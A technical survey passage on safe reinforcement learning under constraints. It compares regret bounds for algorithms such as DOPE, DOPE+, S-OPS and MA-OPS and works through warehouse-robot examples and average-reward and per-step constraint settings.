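Each episode that plays the baseline loses at most H in reward, so the total loss is at most H/d times the sum of (1 − λ)(w − b). The learner only considers candidates that could be feasible, so w − b is at most the gap between a candidate's pessimistic and optimistic costs. This gap shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the amount of data, so the sum is of order √K and the loss from playing the baseline is of order √K/d.

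Before the first episode, the learner has no data, so w is H, the largest possible cost. With H = 2, the robot then plays the baseline with probability 1.75/1.80 = 35/36 and its candidate with probability 1/36. The candidate's probability is always at least d/H.

### Mixing inside a linear programme

Before each episode, OptPess-LP, DOPE and DOPE+ solve a linear programme to find the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is at most b. The pessimistic cost includes a penalty for each state-action pair, which shrinks as the learner visits that pair. Since a policy's cost is linear in its occupancy measure, the chosen policy can include a poorly known action if it takes that action rarely enough.

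The penalties may rule out the best feasible policy π⋆. Suppose its pessimistic cost is b + e and the learner already knows the baseline's cost accurately. A mixture that plays π⋆ with probability d/(d + e), and the baseline otherwise, still meets the limit. It gives up at most He/(d + e) in reward. To make up for this, the learner adds H/d to the estimated reward for each unit of cost penalty. The mixture's estimated reward then rises by

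d/(d + e) × He/d = He/(d + e),

which covers the loss. The solution of the linear programme therefore has an estimated reward of at least R(π⋆), and the regret is at most the sum of the estimation errors. The bonuses are H/d times the cost penalties, so 1/d appears here as well.

OptPess-LP, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, plays the baseline alone until the baseline's pessimistic cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the threshold. From then on, policies close to the baseline also pass the test, and the learner can gradually move away from it. After n visits to a state and action, the penalty is of order HS/√n.

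*DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) reduced the penalty to order H√(S/n), which removes a factor of √S from the regret. Its linear programme also chooses the most favourable transition probabilities that fit the data, as OptCMDP does. DOPE plays its baseline for a set number of episodes, of order S²AH⁴/d², before first solving the programme.

In one of their simulations, a device plays video from a buffer that holds up to 20 packets. At each of 10 steps, the learner picks a fast connection, which delivers a packet with probability 0.9, or a slow one, which does so with probability 0.1. It tries to keep the buffer from running empty but may use the fast connection on at most five steps on average. The baseline uses it on one step on average, so the margin is 4. Neither algorithm broke the limit. DOPE's regret grew linearly at first and then slowed to a √K rate, while OptPess-LP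 had not yet explored enough for its regret growth to slow. In theory, DOPE also has a shorter baseline phase, at about 550,000 episodes compared with 46 million for OptPess-LP, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### A smaller penalty in DOPE+

*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reduced the main part of the penalty further, to order √(HS/n). Its algorithm, DOPE+, uses the same bound on the total variance along an episode that Liu, Li and Yang later used for signed violation. This removes a factor of √H from the regret and a factor of H from the length of the baseline phase.

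Yu and colleagues also corrected a mistake in DOPE. DOPE's proof requires penalties that never increase as data accumulate, since otherwise the baseline could stop passing the test. But its penalty depends on the estimated transition probabilities and can increase when a rare next state appears for the first time. They replaced it with a slightly larger penalty that depends only on the number of visits.

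In a simulation with three states and H = 30, DOPE+ had less regret than DOPE over 200,000 episodes, and neither algorithm exceeded the limit. The experiment presumably used smaller constants than the theorem, whose penalty includes a term of at least 10,000 × H²S²/n, where n is the number of visits. That is still about 405 after 200,000 visits, although the cost of a single step is at most 1.

DOPE+ as published also has a problem that the paper doesn't mention. It caps the estimated reward of each step at

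B = 1 + √(ln(HSAK/δ)).

The cap also applies to the bonus that is supposed to make up for the cost penalty. Consider a one-step warehouse with a threshold of 0.5 and three routes:

| Route | Reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Usual (baseline) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Known new route | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Untried new route | 1 | 0.5 |

The best policy always takes the untried route. For a million deliveries and δ = 0.01, the cap is about 5.4, and the untried route's pessimistic cost is at least 4.4. Replacing the usual route with the known new one gains 0.5 in reward for 0.2 in cost, or 2.5 units of reward per unit of cost. Replacing it with the untried route appears to gain at most 5.0 for 4.0 in cost, or about 1.25 per unit. The linear programme therefore divides the deliveries equally between the usual route and the known new one. The robot earns 0.65 per delivery and never finds the better route,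 so its regret is proportional to K.

This can happen from the start if the robot tries the 0.9 route first. Without the cap, the untried route's estimated reward would be above 130 and the robot would soon take it. However, the rest of the proof appears to rely on the cap. The penalty contains another term of order √K/n, and uncapped bonuses based on that term could increase the leading term of the regret. DOPE and OptPess-LP have no such cap. The DOPE+ bounds below are as stated in the paper.

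### S-OPS and adversarial rewards

The algorithms so far assume that rewards come from a fixed distribution. S-OPS, by Stradi and colleagues, lets an adversary choose them. It mixes its candidate with the baseline from the first episode:

1. It updates its estimates of costs and transition probabilities.
2. It moves the candidate's occupancy measure towards actions that have recently done well.
3. If the result can't be feasible under optimistic cost estimates, it replaces it with the nearest occupancy measure that can.
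4. It computes the new candidate's pessimistic cost w and the baseline probability λ.
5. It picks one of the two policies at random and follows it for the whole episode.

The second step is difficult because the learner sees rewards only for the actions it takes. S-OPS works with losses instead of rewards, and divides each observed loss by an upper estimate of the probability of reaching that state and taking that action. If the robot takes an action on one delivery in 36, the observed loss is multiplied by about 36. This keeps the estimates roughly right on average but makes them noisier when the margin is small.

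The original analysis gave a regret of order √K/d² for margins below 1. Zuo and Stradi improved this to √K/d without changing the algorithm's main steps. If the learner rarely runs its candidate, it gathers data about it slowly, and the possible excess w − b remains large. The older proof counted the full excess in every episode, so its bound had an extra factor of H/d to account for the slow learning. Zuo and Stradi instead use the rearranged formula for λ, which multiplies the excess by 1 − λ, the probability of running the candidate. Data about the candidate arrive at this same rate, so the smaller weight on the excess cancels the effect of slower learning. For H = 12 and d = 0.05, the new leading term is 240 times smaller.

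The new analysis also requires only an upper bound on the baseline's cost, whereas the original assumed that the learner knew the cost exactly.

### Searching for a better baseline

The regret of S-OPS is proportional to 1/d even when policies much safer than the baseline exist. Zuo and Stradi's algorithm, MA-OPS, first looks for one of these policies and then runs S-OPS with it as the new baseline.

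During the search, MA-OPS ignores rewards and uses optimistic costs and transition probabilities to find the policy with the largest margin the data allow. This optimistic margin is at least ζ with high probability. MA-OPS then computes the same policy's pessimistic margin, which the policy's true margin almost certainly meets or exceeds. It mixes the policy with the original baseline, using the formula for λ, until either the pessimistic margin or the original baseline's margin d is at least half the optimistic margin. The search then ends, and the chosen baseline has a margin of at least ζ/2, although the learner does not need to know ζ.

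In the warehouse with the north and south routes, the threshold is 0.5, d = 0.01 and ζ = 0.1. Suppose north is the safe route, with a true cost of 0.4, and the robot estimates from its data that this cost is between 0.25 and 0.55. The optimistic margin is 0.25 and the pessimistic one is −0.05, so the robot continues the search and takes the usual route with probability 0.05/0.06 = 5/6. Once the range narrows to between 0.37 and 0.43, the margins are 0.13 and 0.07. The search ends because 0.07 is more than half of 0.13. North becomes the new baseline, with a margin seven times as large as before.

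The length of the search follows from the gap between the two margins:

- While the search continues, the gap is more than ζ/2.
- Over n episodes in which the learner runs its candidates, the gaps add up to at most order H²S√(An), up to logarithms. Comparing this with nζ/2 shows that n is at most of order H⁴S²A/ζ², and that the gaps sum to at most order H⁴S²A/ζ.
- Before each of these episodes, the learner plays the baseline λ/(1 − λ) times on average. By the formula for λ, this is at most the gap divided by d.

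The whole search therefore takes Õ(H⁴S²A/(dζ)) episodes. The total regret scales with K, d and ζ as Õ(√K/ζ + 1/(dζ)), which matches the lower bound for learners that are safe in every episode.

MA-OPS updates its estimates only after running a candidate, and discards the data from baseline episodes. This simplifies the proof but can be wasteful. For example, the slow baseline from the first section has a guaranteed margin of 0.05 but a true margin of 0.25. If the robot measured the cost of this baseline, it could establish a margin close to the full slack in about H²/ζ² episodes, without exploring. The general lower bound doesn't rule this out, because its hard problems have baselines whose costs the learner already knows exactly.

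### Starting without a safe policy

CV-OPS, the algorithm by Stradi and colleagues that accepts a bounded violation while it looks for a baseline, searches with two learning algorithms. One chooses policies to reduce a weighted sum of the costs, and the other shifts the weights towards whichever constraint the policies are violating most. If a robot has limits on blocked crews and battery use, the weights move towards battery use when the policies violate that limit more. The search ends when the observed costs are far enough below their thresholds that neither chance nor the two algorithms' regret could explain the difference. A policy that picks one of the past policies at random then becomes the baseline for S-OPS. With high probability, CV-OPS's estimate of this baseline's margin is at least ζ/2 and at most the true margin.

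According to the theorem, the search takes a number of episodes of order 1/ζ⁴, and each can exceed the threshold by up to H. Stradi and colleagues note that a learning algorithm without a logarithm in its regret bound would reduce this to 1/ζ². But that isn't necessary. The search ends once the number of episodes t satisfies a condition of the form

tζ ≥ c√(t ln t),

where c doesn't depend on t or ζ. Solving this directly gives a t of order c²/ζ², up to a logarithm. For a slack of 0.01, 1/ζ² is 10,000 and 1/ζ⁴ is 100 million.

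The regret theorem for CV-OPS has a leading term of order √K/min(ζ, ζ²). The newer analysis of S-OPS improves this to √K/ζ because it needs only an upper bound on the baseline's cost, which the search provides. The improved term matches the lower bound. Neither paper states this result, but it follows from combining the two.

Liu and colleagues have another algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, for a learner that knows the margin by which some policy satisfies the constraint but not which policy it is. The algorithm tightens the constraint threshold by an amount that shrinks like 1/√k in episode k. Its violation doesn't grow with K either, but the theorem bounds only signed violation, so unsafe episodes could continue as long as safe ones offset them.

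### The remaining factors of S and H

The table gives the bounds in common notation, ignoring logarithms. The number of states in the papers on S-OPS and MA-OPS is written as HS, as it was for CPD-PO. The last column compares the √K term with the lower bound √(SAH⁵K)/ζ. This lower bound comes from the tree problems with a depot and has no published proof.

| Algorithm | Term in √K | Term that doesn't grow with K | Rewards | Factor above the lower bound |
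|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | √(S³AH⁶K)/d | S³AH⁵/min(d, d²) | fixed distribution | S√H × ζ/d |
| DOPE | √(S²AH⁶K)/d | omitted in the theorem | fixed distribution | √(HS) × ζ/d |
| DOPE+ | √(S²AH⁵K)/d | S³AH⁵/d² | fixed distribution | √S × ζ/d |
| S-OPS, original analysis | √(S²AH⁸K)/min(d, d²) | – | adversarial | √(H³S) × ζ/min(d, d²) |
| S-OPS, new analysis | √(S²AH⁶K)/d | S³AH⁴/d | adversarial | √(HS) × ζ/d |
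| MA-OPS | √(S²AH⁶K)/ζ | S³AH⁵/(dζ) | adversarial | √(HS) |

With 10 states, 12 steps and a slack five times the baseline margin, the factor is about 173 for OptPess-LP, 55 for both DOPE and the new analysis of S-OPS, 16 for DOPE+ and 11 for MA-OPS. MA-OPS has a smaller leading term than DOPE+ whenever ζ/d exceeds √H.

The regret bound for DOPE+ exceeds the unconstrained lower bound √(SAH³K) by a factor of H√S/d. Yu and colleagues conclude that its dependence on H is optimal if the margin d is of order H. The depot problems show that a factor of H/ζ is unavoidable for any slack ζ in their range, so the dependence on H is also optimal for smaller margins, provided d is within a constant factor of ζ.

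Liu, Li and Yang's method for avoiding the √S factor doesn't carry over directly, because a safe learner needs a reliable cost bound for each policy before running it.

MA-OPS has an extra factor of √H because its analysis doesn't use the smaller total variance that DOPE+ relies on. Using it might tighten the cost estimates. But S-OPS also needs upper estimates of how often each policy visits each state to handle adversarial rewards, and the errors in those upper estimates contribute a term of the same order.

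The terms that don't grow with K are further from any lower bound. The proof for MA-OPS actually gives

S²AH⁵/(dζ) + S³AH⁴/ζ,

which is smaller than the bound in the theorem. When d is below H/S, the search term is the larger of the two.

The lower bound of order 1/(dζ) is for problems with one step, but it's easy to extend to H steps. Suppose the robot chooses its route at the first step, and this choice determines the reward and cost of every later step. If the route is blocked, each later step costs 1. The margins d and ζ are then about H times as large as in the one-step problem, while each delivery reveals the same information as before. The robot still needs as many deliveries to find the safe route, which is now of order H²/(dζ), and it loses a reward of order H on most of them. The lower bound becomes

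regret ≥ Ω(H³/(dζ)).

This leaves a factor of H²S²A between the lower bound and the search term. For S = 10, A = 2, H = 12, d = 0.05 and ζ = 0.25, the search term is about 332 million episodes and the lower bound is about 11,500, ignoring constants and logarithms in both. No known result shows whether a safe search has to take longer when there are more states or actions.

### Running DOPE+ after the MA-OPS search

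When rewards come from a fixed distribution and there is only one constraint, a learner could use the MA-OPS search to find a better baseline and then switch to DOPE+. No paper analyses this combination, but the existing bounds suggest a regret of

Õ(√(S²AH⁵K)/ζ + S²AH⁵/(dζ) + S³AH⁵/ζ²).

The leading term would then exceed the lower bound by only √S, whatever the original margin.

DOPE+ assumes the learner knows the baseline's exact cost, but the search returns only an upper bound. This shouldn't matter much. If DOPE+ uses the upper bound instead, it waits longer before leaving the baseline and adds larger bonuses to rewards, so both errors are on the safe side. The regret bound then uses the guaranteed margin, which is at least ζ/2. The OptPess-LP paper relaxes the same assumption for its own algorithm.

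The cap on estimated rewards is a more serious obstacle. In the three-route warehouse, the baseline already has the largest possible margin, so a search wouldn't change it, and DOPE+ would still never try the best route. The combination needs a version of DOPE+ that keeps the smaller penalty without the cap. Using DOPE instead would avoid the problem, but its extra factor of √H would give the combination the same leading term as MA-OPS.

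## Average-reward problems and constraints on every step

An episodic learner returns to the same starting point after each episode, however badly the episode went. A robot that works around the clock is never reset, so it has to get out of any bad situation on its own. Its reward and cost are averages per step over a long run of T steps.

Let J⋆ be the highest long-run average reward of any policy whose average cost is at most b per step. Regret is TJ⋆ minus the total reward, and violation is the total cost minus Tb. Both can be negative. They are computed from the actual rewards and costs, so even the best policy's regret and violation can fluctuate by about √T. The slack ζ is now a cost per step and is at most 1.

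### A dock and a yard

Suppose the warehouse robot can work at a dock or rest in a yard. Each step of work has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and each step of rest has neither. The average cost must not exceed 1/2. To move between the dock and the yard, the robot waits at a gate that opens with probability 1/10 at each step. A wait therefore takes 10 steps on average, and each step of waiting has no reward and a cost of 1/2.

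If the robot works for m steps, changes places, rests for m steps and changes back, its average cost is exactly 1/2. Its average reward is m/(2m + 20), which is 0.25 for m = 10 and 0.495 for m = 1,000. Each change of place earns 5 less reward than an average of 1/2 per step would.

Between episodes, a learner can switch from a safe policy to an exploratory one without losing time. In the average-reward setting, switching can take time. A robot that tosses a fair coin at every step between "go to the dock and work" and "go to the yard and rest" spends half its time at the gate and earns only 1/4 per step. If it tosses the coin less often, it wastes less time, but its cost builds up during each long stay at the dock. To keep its regret at order √T, it can move between the dock and the yard only about √T times.

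The bias function of a policy measures how much the starting state matters. The bias of a state is the expected sum, over a run that starts there, of each step's reward minus the policy's long-run average reward. The span, written sp here and H in many papers, is the largest bias minus the smallest. Under the policy "go to the dock and work", a robot that starts in the yard earns 10 less in total than one that starts at the dock, so the span is 10. One unlucky transition can reduce future reward by at most the span, so the span plays the role of the horizon.

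The transient time bound B is a second replacement for the horizon. Under a given policy, the process may pass through states that it eventually leaves for good. B is the longest expected time it can spend in such states, over all starting states and all deterministic policies. In the warehouse, B is also 10.

Chen, Jain and Luo (2022), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes with Constraints*, show how changing policies affects regret. While a learner follows one policy, its expected total reward differs from the policy's long-run average reward times the number of steps by at most the span of the policy's bias function. Each policy change adds the difference between the old and new bias functions at the current state. The sum of these differences is small only if the learner changes its policy rarely or by small amounts.

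### What the learner must be able to reach

If a single wrong move can trap the learner forever, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T. Most papers therefore assume that the process is weakly communicating, which means that, apart from states that every policy eventually leaves for good, the learner can get from any state to any other. The dock and yard example satisfies this assumption but isn't ergodic, a stronger condition under which every policy keeps visiting every state, because a robot can stay at the dock forever.

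With a constraint, a weakly communicating problem may have no optimal stationary policy (one whose action probabilities depend only on the current state). In the warehouse, longer stays bring the average reward closer to 1/2, but no stationary policy reaches it. A stationary policy that works or rests for m steps per visit on average has a span of m/2, so the span also grows without limit as the stays lengthen. Chen and colleagues cite a textbook theorem to show that an optimal stationary policy exists. In *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) note that such a policy may not exist, and they assume that one does. One would exist in the warehouse if the robot could also idle at the dock at no cost, since it could then work on half its steps without going through the gate.

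### Upper bounds over T steps

The algorithm in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) keeps both regret and constraint violation to order T^(2/3), but its analysis doesn't extend to weakly communicating problems. *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* studies a learner that must meet its constraints while it learns. According to Chen and colleagues, the learner's regret is of order T^(3/4), even though it is given the transition probabilities and a safe starting policy.

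For ergodic problems, Chen and colleagues reduce regret to order √T and violation to a constant. Their algorithm changes its policy gradually, which keeps the bias functions from changing abruptly, and tightens the cost threshold by an amount of order 1/√T. The proof shows that violation is at most zero with high probability for large enough T. The constant is needed only for shorter runs, where the tightening would use up too much of the slack. The regret bound contains a factor of 1/ζ and several powers of the time until the starting state stops mattering and the time needed to visit every state.

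For weakly communicating problems, they divide the run into blocks of L steps and plan each block as if it were an episode. There are two main sources of error:

- The state at the start of a block can cost up to sp in reward, which adds up to sp × T/L.
- The errors in the estimated transition probabilities add up to about √(S²ALT). This grows with L because the planned rewards within a block can differ by as much as L between states.

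Setting L to (T/(S²A))^(1/3) balances the two and gives a bound of order T^(2/3). For ten states, two actions and a million steps, L is about 17 and the bound is about 58,000 times the span, ignoring constants and logarithms.

A second version rules out plans in which the expected future reward or cost differs between states by more than twice the corresponding span of the best policy. The estimation error then no longer grows with L, and regret and violation are both of order sp × S√(AT), or about 14,000 times the span in the same example. However, the extra conditions make the set of possible plans non-convex, and there is no known efficient way to search it.

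Yu and colleagues were the first to reach √T for both regret and constraint violation with an efficient algorithm. A Lagrange multiplier is hard to use here because every update changes the reward that the learner plans for, and therefore the bias functions. Yu and colleagues instead add the running total of cost minus threshold to the state, and use a fixed rule to penalise the learner whenever that total rises above zero. The learner knows how each action changes the total, so it has no additional transition probabilities to estimate.

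For example, let T = 10,000 and ζ = 1/4. When the total is below zero, there is no penalty. Between 0 and √T = 100, the penalty for each further unit of cost rises steadily from 0 to 2/ζ = 8, and above 100 it stays at 8. The sum of the penalties over the whole run depends only on the final total. Violating the constraint can gain at most about 1/ζ = 4 in reward per unit, so a large final violation loses more in penalties than it gains in reward. The modified rewards stay bounded because the penalty never exceeds 8 per unit. They would not if the penalty kept growing with the total.

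The regret bound is of order

(sp_r + (1 + sp_c + sp_c²)/ζ) × S²A√T,

where sp_r and sp_c are the best policy's spans for reward and cost. The violation bound is similar but has no 1/ζ. The factor S²A is larger than the S√A of the inefficient algorithm partly because the learner updates its estimates only once every √T steps. It may therefore visit each of the SA state-action pairs up to √T times before it can use what it observes.

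| Algorithm | Assumption | Regret | Violation | Efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, gradual policy changes | ergodic | √T/ζ | constant | yes |
| Chen and colleagues, planning in blocks | weakly communicating | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) | yes |
| Chen and colleagues, with limits on the span | weakly communicating | √T | √T | no |
| Yu and colleagues | weakly communicating | √T | √T | yes |

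In all four cases, the learner knows the reward and cost functions. The first and last algorithms also require knowing the slack, and the last three require knowing the best policy's spans. A direct implementation of the algorithm by Yu and colleagues, though described as efficient, takes on the order of 2 × 10¹⁷ operations for ten states, two actions and a million steps. In their simulations of 32,000 steps, its regret and violation both grew more slowly than the number of steps. Planning in blocks had negative regret in the same simulations, but its violation grew linearly.

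### A lower bound for learners with a simulator

In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, Wei, Li and Yang prove a bound for a learner that has a simulator and must return a policy that meets the constraint exactly. To get within η of the best average reward, it needs at least of order

SA(B + sp)/(η²ζ²)

samples, up to logarithms. Their algorithm matches this. If the returned policy may miss the requirement by η, the algorithm doesn't need the factor 1/ζ², just as in discounted problems.

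In the hard problems for the B term, the agent chooses among many gambles. A gamble usually changes nothing, but with probability 1/B it sends the agent permanently to a good or a bad state. When it does, one gamble leads to the good state with probability 1/2 + ηζ, and the others with probability 1/2 − ηζ. As in the discounted problems, this difference of order ηζ changes the best average reward by order η. On average, only one sample in B reveals an outcome, so the learner needs about B/(η²ζ²) samples of each gamble.

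For the span term, Wei, Li and Yang first prove a bound with the diameter in place of the span. The diameter is the expected time the quickest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the worst pair of states. They then replace the diameter with the span, arguing that the span is never larger. This holds for the span of the best policy in an unconstrained problem, but they define the span as a maximum over all policies, which can exceed the diameter. In the dock and yard, the diameter is 10 while the span has no upper limit. Chen and colleagues found the same mistake in two earlier papers on constrained problems. The mistake doesn't affect the diameter bound, but the span bound needs a direct check of the spans in the hard problems.

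### Whether it implies a regret bound

The paper states no regret bound, and none follows directly. In the problems for the B term, a learner with a simulator can try a gamble repeatedly, but a learner in the real environment is stuck after the first outcome. Its regret can then grow linearly in T however well it learns, so this construction is no use for regret bounds in weakly communicating problems.

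The span term fails to convert for another reason. The episodic conversion works because a randomly chosen past policy does, on average, as well as the learner did. Without resets, a learner can change its policy at every step, so its total reward may not match the long-run averages of the policies it used.

The tree problems with a depot give a regret bound without this conversion. In outline, each trip through the tree or to the depot now ends at random, after about sp steps on average, and the robot returns to the start. Since every policy keeps returning there, no policy has a span of a larger order. The robot makes about T/sp trips in T steps, and the slack per trip is about sp × ζ. The episodic bound for fixed transitions was √(SAH⁴K)/ζ. With sp in place of H, T/sp in place of K and the slack per trip in place of ζ, it becomes

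√(SA × sp⁴ × T/sp)/(sp × ζ) = √(SA × sp × T)/ζ.

This holds for learners whose expected violation is at most zero. Treating each simulated sample as a step and applying the episodic conversion anyway would give the same figure. For learners that may exceed the limit by a total of order √(SA × sp × T), the factor 1/ζ disappears. The inefficient algorithm by Chen and colleagues is within a factor of √(S × sp) of that weaker bound. This factor is 10 for ten states and a span of 10.

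A small version of these problems, in which every policy visits every state, gives a lower bound of order √T/ζ for ergodic problems. The ergodic algorithm by Chen and colleagues therefore has the best possible dependence on T and ζ once its violation is at most zero. It's less clear how to reach zero violation in weakly communicating problems. In an ergodic problem, tightening the threshold sacrifices little reward because some stationary policy's occupancy is exactly the average of the best policy's and a cautious policy's. If the cautious policy stays in a distant set of states, a stationary policy can only approximate that average by staying longer in each set before switching, which increases its span. All the zero-violation guarantees listed by Yu and colleagues assume an ergodic process.

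### A limit on every single step

An average constraint lets a robot take a risky action as long as it does so rarely. Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, return to the episodic setting and put a safety limit on every step. Each transition has a safety value, which the learner observes with noise and which must never exceed the limit. An action is unsafe if it has any chance of leading to a transition whose value exceeds the limit, and a state is unsafe if every action there is unsafe.

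Mixing a doubtful action with a safe one no longer helps, so the learner needs another way to explore. Shi and colleagues assume that safety values and transition probabilities are linear in f known features (d in the paper's notation). They also assume that there are intermediate actions between the known safe action and any other, and that similar actions have similar rewards and consequences. A robot, for example, can then raise its speed gradually and use what it observes at low speeds to predict what happens at higher ones.

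The learner starts with one safe path through the episode, including its safety values. It also needs the set of next states each action can lead to, though not their probabilities. The learner might enter an unsafe state if this set left out a possible next state, and might never try the best action if the set included an impossible one.

The bounds depend on a step margin μ, which the paper calls Δ_c. This is the limit minus the highest safety value on the known path, minus an allowance for how much an action's safety value can vary with the next state. For any safe algorithm, Shi and colleagues state that regret is at least the larger of

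fH√K/(16√2) and H/(24μ²),

provided K is at least 32 times that value. The term with √K is the ordinary price of learning and doesn't involve safety. The other has the same form as the 1/d² bound for bandits, with μ in place of the baseline's margin d. Similar reasoning explains it, since the learner needs about 1/μ² noisy observations to tell whether a better action is safe.

The LSVI-NEW algorithm plans backward from the last step. It allows an action only if, for every possible next state, the action's pessimistic safety value is within the limit and that state also has an allowed action. This keeps the robot out of an aisle that is safe to enter but leads only to unsafe places. The algorithm adds bonuses for uncertainty about the current step, later steps and the first step, because uncertainty at any step can keep the learner away from the best path. Its regret is of order √(f³H⁶K)/μ,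 up to logarithmic factors.

Shi and colleagues put the gap between their bounds at a factor of H²√f. For large K, however, the ratio of the upper bound to the lower is H²√f/μ, because the margin μ appears only in the part of the lower bound that doesn't grow with K. For ten features, 12 steps and μ = 0.01, that part is 5,000, and it is larger than the part that grows with K only up to about 890,000 episodes. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the upper bound exceeds the maximum possible loss, HK, until about 2 × 10¹¹ episodes.

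A simple example that is not in their paper shows that the √K term must also grow as the margin shrinks. Suppose the robot chooses a speed x between 0 and 1 at the start of each delivery and earns x at each of H steps. The safety value of the first step is 0.5 − μ + θx, the limit is 0.5, and the noise is Gaussian with variance 1. The slope θ is either μ, which makes full speed just safe, or μ + κ, which makes μ/(μ + κ) the highest safe speed.

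With κ = 1/(2√K), the relative entropy after K deliveries is at most 1/8, and the probability of any event differs by at most 1/4 between the two cases. A robot that is safe throughout the run with probability at least 1 − δ in the steeper case must stay at or below μ/(μ + κ) there. In the other case, it therefore does the same with probability at least 3/4 − δ, although full speed would be safe. If κ is at most μ, this costs it at least

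KH × κ/(μ + κ) ≥ H√K/(4μ).

For μ = 0.01, H = 12 and a million deliveries, κ is 0.0005. The robot has to stay below 95.3% of full speed and loses about 571,000 in reward. The reasoning is the same as for the busy and quiet warehouses, except that the robot guards against a tiny possible excess by slowing down on every delivery instead of occasionally taking a detour. For a fixed number of features, LSVI-NEW therefore has the best possible dependence on K and μ, with a remaining gap of a factor of H².
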